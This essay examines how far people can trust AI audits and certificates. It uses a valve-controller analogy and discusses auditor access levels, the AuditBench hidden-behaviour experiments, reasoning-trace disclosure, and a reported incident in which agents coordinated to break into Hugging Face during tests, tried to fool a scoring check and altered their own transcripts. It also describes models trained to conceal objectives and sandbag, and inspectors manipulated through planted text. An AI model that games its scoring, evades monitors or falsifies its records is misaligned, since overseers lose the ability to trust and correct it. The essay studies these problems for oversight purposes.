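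Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the day and see whether she was right. Similarly, Ana can count floods at the plants Carla has certified. Someone who claims that a language model has no hidden tendency to misbehave is much harder to judge, because there is no particular day on which everyone can see whether the claim was true.

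Other philosophers object that reliance on experts gives people knowledge without understanding. Duncan Pritchard imagines a young child whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is true includes the ability to draw conclusions about similar cases, and that people don't usually gain this ability from being told the answer.

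Hardwig could accept this, because he was defending the rationality of a belief, not the believer's understanding of it. Experts can still pass on understanding, as teachers do, but whether they succeed depends on what they say and what the listener already knows. Telling Ana "It goes by the clock" gives her some understanding because she knows about tanks and pumps, while telling her "It is safe" does not.

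### Is this still trust in the process?

A certificate marked only "safe" fails the third test for real process information, because Ana can't use it to predict what the valve will do in a new case. She doesn't understand the controller's algorithm, so she has no process basis of her own for trusting it.

Ana's position is still better than Ben's. He can't tell from his 300 mornings what will happen with a faster pump. If Carla considered faster pumps and found the network's rule adequate, her certificate covers them even though nobody has tried one. If she had found that the network ignored the water level, she would have refused to sign. Ana's trust therefore depends indirectly on the process, through Carla, although Ana's own evidence is mostly about Carla's performance and motives.

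Delegated understanding has two weaknesses that first-hand understanding lacks. If something unexpected happens at night and Carla doesn't answer the phone, Ana can't work out what to do. And after a flood, Ana can't tell whether Carla made one mistake or all her certificates are worthless.

Attaching reasons to the certificate would help with both. Lumbroso argues that when an approval is passed along a chain, everyone has to trust it and no one learns anything from it. Anyone qualified can examine a recorded reason, however many people have passed it on. If Carla's certificate reads "safe while the pump delivers 8 litres a minute, because the valve opens after ten minutes", Ana can check the pump, do the arithmetic, and so recover part of the process basis.

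### Medicines, aircraft and company accounts

Some certifiers understand how the thing they certify works, and others check whether it performs well or whether someone followed the rules.

A medicines regulator can approve a drug without knowing how it works. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration requires substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug is effective, and if the mechanism is unknown, the prescribing information must state this. The agency's reviewers understand chemistry, statistics and trial design. They examine the trial data, inspect factories, and watch for side effects after approval, because trials are too small to detect rare ones. A patient who trusts the agency is mostly relying on its judgment of how well the drug performs.

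Aircraft certification relies much more on understanding. A manufacturer must show that a wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers calculate the load at which the wing should fail and usually bend a real wing to check. If it holds up as they calculated, the test supports a theory they can also apply to untested loads. Under flight software standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements.

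However, manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf, and what they know may not reach anyone else. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials evaluating it didn't know. Pilots generally didn't know it existed. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's engineers had written the software's rule and could have read it, so the failure came from people not passing on what they knew.

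Financial auditors check a company's accounts against written accounting rules. They examine a sample of transactions, test internal controls, and give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. They understand the rules well, but they don't certify that the business is a good one, and the company they audit pays them. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist, although the audit firm EY had approved its accounts for years.

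| Certifier | What approval mainly establishes | Does anyone need to understand the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator | In trials, the benefits for a particular condition outweighed the harms | No |
| Aircraft regulator | The design meets safety standards | Yes, but often the manufacturer's engineers more than the regulator |
| Financial auditor | The accounts follow the rules, as far as samples and controls show | Yes, for the accounting rules but not the prospects of the business |

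### When nobody in the chain understands

Ana can't inherit an understanding that Carla doesn't have, and neural networks may differ from aircraft in this respect. Hardwig's 99 physicists each understood part of their experiment, and together they presumably understood all of it. A language model has parts that nobody understands, and even Lindsey and colleagues' successful tracings were incomplete. A user who trusts a model because of such research can inherit only what the researchers report of those partial accounts.

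A longer chain of trust doesn't help. Suppose Ana trusts her manager, who trusts a regulator, who trusts the developer, who trusts its own tests. The chain ends in evidence of performance, and Ana would be wrong to think that someone in it knows how the network works. People can reasonably trust performance evidence, as they do in medicine, but Ana would then have to ask how many tests there were and whether the test conditions resembled those in her plant.

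Formal verification can establish that a network has a particular property without anyone understanding how the network works. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* that testing covers a finite set of cases, while a proof covers every possible input. An engineer writes the network and a desired property as logical formulas, and a program called a solver either proves that the network always has the property or finds a counterexample.

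Carla could ask a solver whether the valve opens whenever the level reading is at least 80. If the network's weights are 1 and 0, the solver would prove that it does. If they are 0 and 8, the solver could return a counterexample in which the reading is 80 at five minutes, but the total is only 40 and the valve stays shut. A pump that delivers 16 litres a minute would produce that case, so Carla would find the danger without thinking of a faster pump or interpreting the weights.

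The proof covers only the property she wrote down. A controller with weights of 1 and 0 would pass and still let the tank overflow if the sensor stuck at 60, because the property is about the sensor reading, not the water level. For a language model, the harder problem is writing the property at all, since nobody can express "gives sound tax advice" as a formula.

### Accountable partial understanding

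When people can't understand a system completely, they can still keep track of who understands what. Dykstra (2026) proposes this for software security in *Accountable partial understanding*, noting that buyers have long relied on outside evaluation of products that no buyer could fully understand. His six conditions would apply to Ana's controller roughly as follows.

| Condition | At Ana's plant |
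|---|---|
| Limited scope and stated assumptions | The certificate covers a 100-litre tank, a pump that delivers 8 litres a minute and a working sensor |
| Evidence that others can inspect | Another engineer can examine Carla's results |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager accepts the remaining risk |
| Visible unknowns | The record states that nobody has tested a drifting sensor |
| Usefulness for action | Ana knows when to use the manual valve |
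| Maintenance over time | A new pump or a retrained network suspends the certificate until Carla has checked it |

Dykstra thinks different people need different kinds of understanding. A developer needs to know what changed and why, while a patient may need to know which decision affected her and how to challenge it. To test whether the arrangement works, he suggests that an auditor change the pump without warning and measure how long it takes anyone at the plant to notice that the certificate no longer applies.

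Dykstra is more worried when an AI system does the examining. A human inspector can lose her licence, works at a speed that reviewers can keep up with, and can say that she doesn't know. Outsiders can manipulate an AI inspector by planting text in the documents it reads, and it may sound equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. Dykstra therefore wants the people or systems that evaluate a claim to be independent of those that produced it. Two models with the same prompts, tools and data don't meet this standard, because a second inspector who repeats the first one's verdict adds nothing. Lumbroso suggests a more modest rule, that every report on a completed task must state what its author did not verify.

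Dykstra's proposal is a conceptual argument that doesn't settle how much understanding is enough, and he doesn't claim that it would eliminate unknown dangers. For a language model, an honest list of unknowns might include most of what happens inside the network, and a user could read it and still not know whether to rely on the model. Such a list would be more useful to Ana, because a line stating that nobody had examined faster pumps would warn her before the plant installed one.

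### Do labels change people's trust?

Most users will never see such a record. They may see a label, and several experiments have tested whether labels affect trust.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss label for digital services and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses. The study had no comparison group, and participants who had just read about the label may have guessed that the researchers expected higher ratings.

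The label requires an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers' example of reliability is keeping the service running, not giving correct answers. In separate interviews with 12 people, some noticed this gap and worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust. Only two of the 12 thought the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched what they had expected the phrase to mean.

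*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) includes three experiments with comparison groups, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first, people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob, and those who saw a certification label trusted it more. In the second, trust was higher still when the label listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as fairness. A list of requirements isn't evidence that a system meets them. People who saw a label also agreed more with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no audit could establish about a program that screens job applications.

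Tausch and colleagues found no such increase. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. The adviser was a human or a robo-adviser, which came with no assurance, a certificate from the German testing agency TÜV, or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly.

| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of knowing how it works (1–5) | Average investment |
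|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment among the robo-advisers could have been due to chance, but people felt significantly more sure that they knew how the verified adviser worked than how the one with no assurance worked. The description of the proof covered what someone had checked, but little about how the adviser chose investments. Delegated understanding may therefore make users feel that they understand a system themselves. The descriptions also included what each kind of assurance did not cover, which may be one reason the labels didn't raise trust.

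### Does the trust follow the quality of the audit?

Suppose that 80% of AI systems are sound, and that a careful auditor approves 95% of the sound systems and 10% of the unsound ones. The careful auditor's approval should raise a user's confidence in a system from 80% to 97%. Approval from a careless auditor who approves every system should leave her confidence at 80%. A user whose trust is well calibrated would therefore give more weight to the careful auditor's approval.

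None of these experiments tested this directly, because the AI systems were imaginary and the researchers didn't compare careful audits with careless ones. The closest evidence comes from *In seal we trust?*, in which Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, but that trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Delegated understanding should work this way if those people have good reasons to trust the institution. Participants most wanted formal verification, although they understood its seals least.

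People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cared about credibility but disagreed about whether outside certification was better than self-certification. Users can also misjudge what an audit covered. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which a seal covering an online shop's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of its products.

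People may also pay more attention to the expert they can see than to whoever checks the expert's work. Kim and colleagues had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser whose advice they couldn't easily verify. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, and in some versions an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants put less trust in advisers who made mistakes, but they didn't trust the assistant more when it visibly corrected them. The task was brief and the stakes were fairly low, so patients might trust a system more after it caught a doctor's error.

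If users can't judge audits, it matters who can obtain a label. Liao and Sundar recommend signs of trustworthiness that are expensive to produce, because dishonest developers will find them harder to fake, but the expense also excludes honest developers who can't afford it. In de Almeida and colleagues' largest experiment, people who had seen one AI system with a label rated the competence and reliability of an unlabelled system at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. All they had learned about the second system was that it lacked a label, which might mean that it had failed an audit or that nobody had paid for one.

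## What can AI auditors establish about a system?

AI auditing includes very different kinds of examination, and each supports a different basis of trust. Suppose Carla spends a week at the company that supplied Ana's valve controller. She could feed the network made-up readings and record when the valve opens. She could read its weights and the operating logs that the supplier used to train it. Or she could leave the network alone and find out whether the supplier tests each retrained version, who can stop a release, and whether anyone tells customers about changes.

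Testing the network's behaviour supports trust based on performance. The usual doubts about a track record apply, including whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Examining the weights and the training can support trust based on process, if the auditor understands what she finds. Training records can also help her judge the system's purpose, because they show which behaviour the developer rewarded. An auditor who had seen OpenAI's plans in April 2025 could have asked whether a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings would encourage flattery.

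Reviewing the developer's procedures mainly supports trust based on purpose, since it checks whether the developer has the means to carry out its intentions. Such a review can also find faults that no test of the model would reveal. For example, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning traces would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the system wasn't running at the time.

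### Levels of access

What an auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets her see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these levels:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to inputs she writes | Run test sets and try to provoke bad answers |
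| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide her attempts |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and freedom to train the model further | Apply interpretability methods, build stronger attacks, look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their causes and choose better tests |

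Reasoning traces are hard to place in this scheme because they are outputs, but an auditor with ordinary access may see only summaries of them. According to Davies and Bearman, developers withhold the raw traces because other companies could use them to train their own models, and because a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Some developers share raw traces under agreed terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models along with their raw traces.

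Training data can be more useful to an auditor than the weights. If Carla reads the plant's logs, she will notice that the network could not have learned from them whether to use the water level or the minutes. She will then know to test a faster pump, even if she can't interpret any of the weights.

### Why output access may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee that none does. Auditors can't try every input, so they try the ones that seem relevant and miss failures that ordinary inputs don't trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

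An auditor with a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, because the gradients used to make saliency maps can also show which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on models with public weights, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models.

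An auditor can train a model further to look for abilities it doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who sees only refusals therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or has only been trained to refuse. This matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers train the model, since other people could then undo the refusal training too.

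Their example for interpretability, an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics, is less convincing. If a classifier couldn't predict from the model's activations whether a user had described herself as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model needs to keep track of what the user said to follow the conversation, so the classifier would nearly always succeed. Its success wouldn't show that the model panders, because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

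*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Testers can easily query an AI system repeatedly, their methods work whatever is inside it, and their results come from the system itself instead of a description of it. The paper also claims that these results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model treats test questions like real ones. The two papers are largely compatible, since the other argues that this minimum is not enough. An audit that relied on documents without running the model would fall short of what either paper recommends.

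Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses on the developer's computers without copying the weights, or work on the premises, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. They add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit those employees.

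Auditors also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an AI auditing institute. After both parties had approved the code that would run there, AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights entered a sealed computing environment, where Google couldn't read the questions and AVERI couldn't see the weights. AVERI then graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. The method gives testers trustworthy black-box results, but nobody published a safety score, so the public learned only that a test had taken place.

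### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers can test how good auditors are by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking people to find it. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

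The exercise showed that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again. Trenton Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by having AI agents investigate the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) then built 56 models for such agents to investigate.

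Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations that displayed it, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

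The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation it wrote ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools available to the investigator | Runs that found the behaviour |
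|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prepared openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a push towards honesty in the target's activations | 22.3% |

Marks and colleagues use a technique that makes the target write the user's messages. The auditor supplies the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model, which learned to predict text, writes what a user might say next. When the auditor tried this on the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the auditor to ask how the model treated people from different companies. It discovered the bias in 29 of 32 runs, but rarely did so with ordinary chat.

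The successful tools in the table depended on a second language model that wrote many different prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, its success rates were between 34.5% and 35%, no better than with chat alone. The investigator did not use the text-continuation tool at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that use activations helped less. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into labelled patterns, helped with a model that was biased against regulating AI. It found patterns about AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found patterns related to the format of programming problems, but this didn't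 help, and the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. Pushing the activations towards honesty did harm because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

These results don't necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, even though the best tools were black-box ones. Those tools require the auditor to write part of the model's answer or remove the conversation format, which a chat window doesn't allow. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the experiment didn't test outside-the-box access. In another exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

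How the researchers hid the behaviour affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden fault would resemble. If it resembled the hardest group, a clean audit would be very weak evidence that the model had no hidden fault.

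A real audit would also be harder in some ways, because the investigator in this test knew that every model had a hidden fault and could make ten guesses. Since the benchmark contains no models without faults, its success rates can't show how often an investigator would report a fault that isn't there. On the other hand, a more capable investigator would probably use the tools better.

### What developers disclose about their models' reasoning

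Auditors who want to monitor a model through its reasoning traces need to know whether the traces are still informative. Davies and Bearman chose five indicators of this from 21 candidates, then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about each by mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | What it measures | Disclosure by all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Whether qualified outsiders can read raw traces and check relevant facts about the network's design | Partial |
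| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the traces match the computation | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with the model's actions alone | Full |

No company reported fully on all five indicators. Davies and Bearman argue that the whole set is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each indicator, which is true only if partial reports count. A partial report might cover a single kind of task, or appear in a research paper instead of the document released with the model. For four of the five indicators, no company has yet shown that full disclosure is practical.

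The comparison covers only what the companies published, so it can't show whether their figures are right. Outsiders can't check the naturalness or faithfulness figures without the raw traces, which is why Davies and Bearman put access first. Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting it. Anthropic has said that it would generally try to share information about a model's architecture with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information could easily leak.

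Disclosure doesn't oblige a company to fix anything either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it reported in the model's traces, and drew much criticism. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to make it keep its models' reasoning readable. They want someone to repeat their comparison with deeper access than public documents allow.

### Reading the records of the Hugging Face attack

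The most detailed example of outsiders reading agents' records came after the attack on Hugging Face. From late July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay for two, but after they told OpenAI that the data were incomplete, the company invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning traces.

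METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart while they attempted the ExploitGym hacking exercises. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

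METR concluded that the agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Someone who knew only about the break-in would probably guess that they wanted to steal the answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the answer to any task. They believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers that they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they set out to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

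This is close to real process information about the agents. It suggests that hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have taken away much of the motive. Nobody could have learned this from the list of files the agents stole.

The evidence had weaknesses that ordinary company records don't. The agents had studied how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and some found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. METR found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

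The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, so it explains much more about the agents than about the company that ran them. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough investigation would also require running the models involved, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, researchers would then retrain models without some of the data to learn what caused the behaviour.

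### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should be present while a company develops its models. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during development, so such tests would have come too late. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it inside the company. OpenAI has pointed out that it has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, but the tests it describes concern the models' capabilities and behaviour more than the company's procedures.

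In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like that of its employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro lists their tasks:

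| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Models while they are still in training, to find and correct faults |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

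Together these tasks cover behaviour, internals and procedures. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) nevertheless said that the arrangement fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them.

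These limits matter most when auditors review procedures. An auditor can measure a monitor's error rate without talking to anyone, but she is unlikely to find out that staff routinely switch it off unless one of them tells her. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations and its decision to act without compulsion, but agreed that the programme doesn't amount to employee-level access.

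### Voluntary promises and legal powers

OpenAI says its programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Under the pledge, each company still decides whom to invite and what to show them.

The European Union's AI Act takes that decision away from the company. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the models, including their source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from August 2026.

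California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol on a public register, through which people could report misconduct. The register would help someone like Ana find out whether other customers had complained about Carla, but it wouldn't ensure that auditors were competent.

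### Independence, secrecy and competence

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also depended on OpenAI for access, since it could not have seen the records without an invitation. METR acknowledges that concern that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it finds.

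Free access can't be the only safeguard, but evidence that auditors disagree with developers is reassuring. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be low, since a poor argument can have a true conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted copy, was more favourable and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Readers learn more from an auditor who approves some arguments and rejects others than from one who approves them all.

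Secrecy limits how much of this information reaches the public. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, and that evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This is a fair reason for redaction, but it doesn't settle who decides what to remove. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. According to a statement at the front of the public version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

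Financial auditors work under stricter rules. Casper and colleagues note that American law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest and that a public board sets common standards for their work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from such practice. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute each specific safety claim a developer makes, then publish the result. Ana would then know exactly which claims the auditor had tested, information that most certificates leave out.

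Rules about conflicts of interest can't make up for methods that don't work, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the independence of the field. Collections of models with known hidden faults can be used to test auditors' methods. A regulator could give an auditor a mixture of faulty and sound models, then publish how many faults she found and how many sound models she wrongly flagged as faulty. Users, who can't judge her methods, could judge these results instead.
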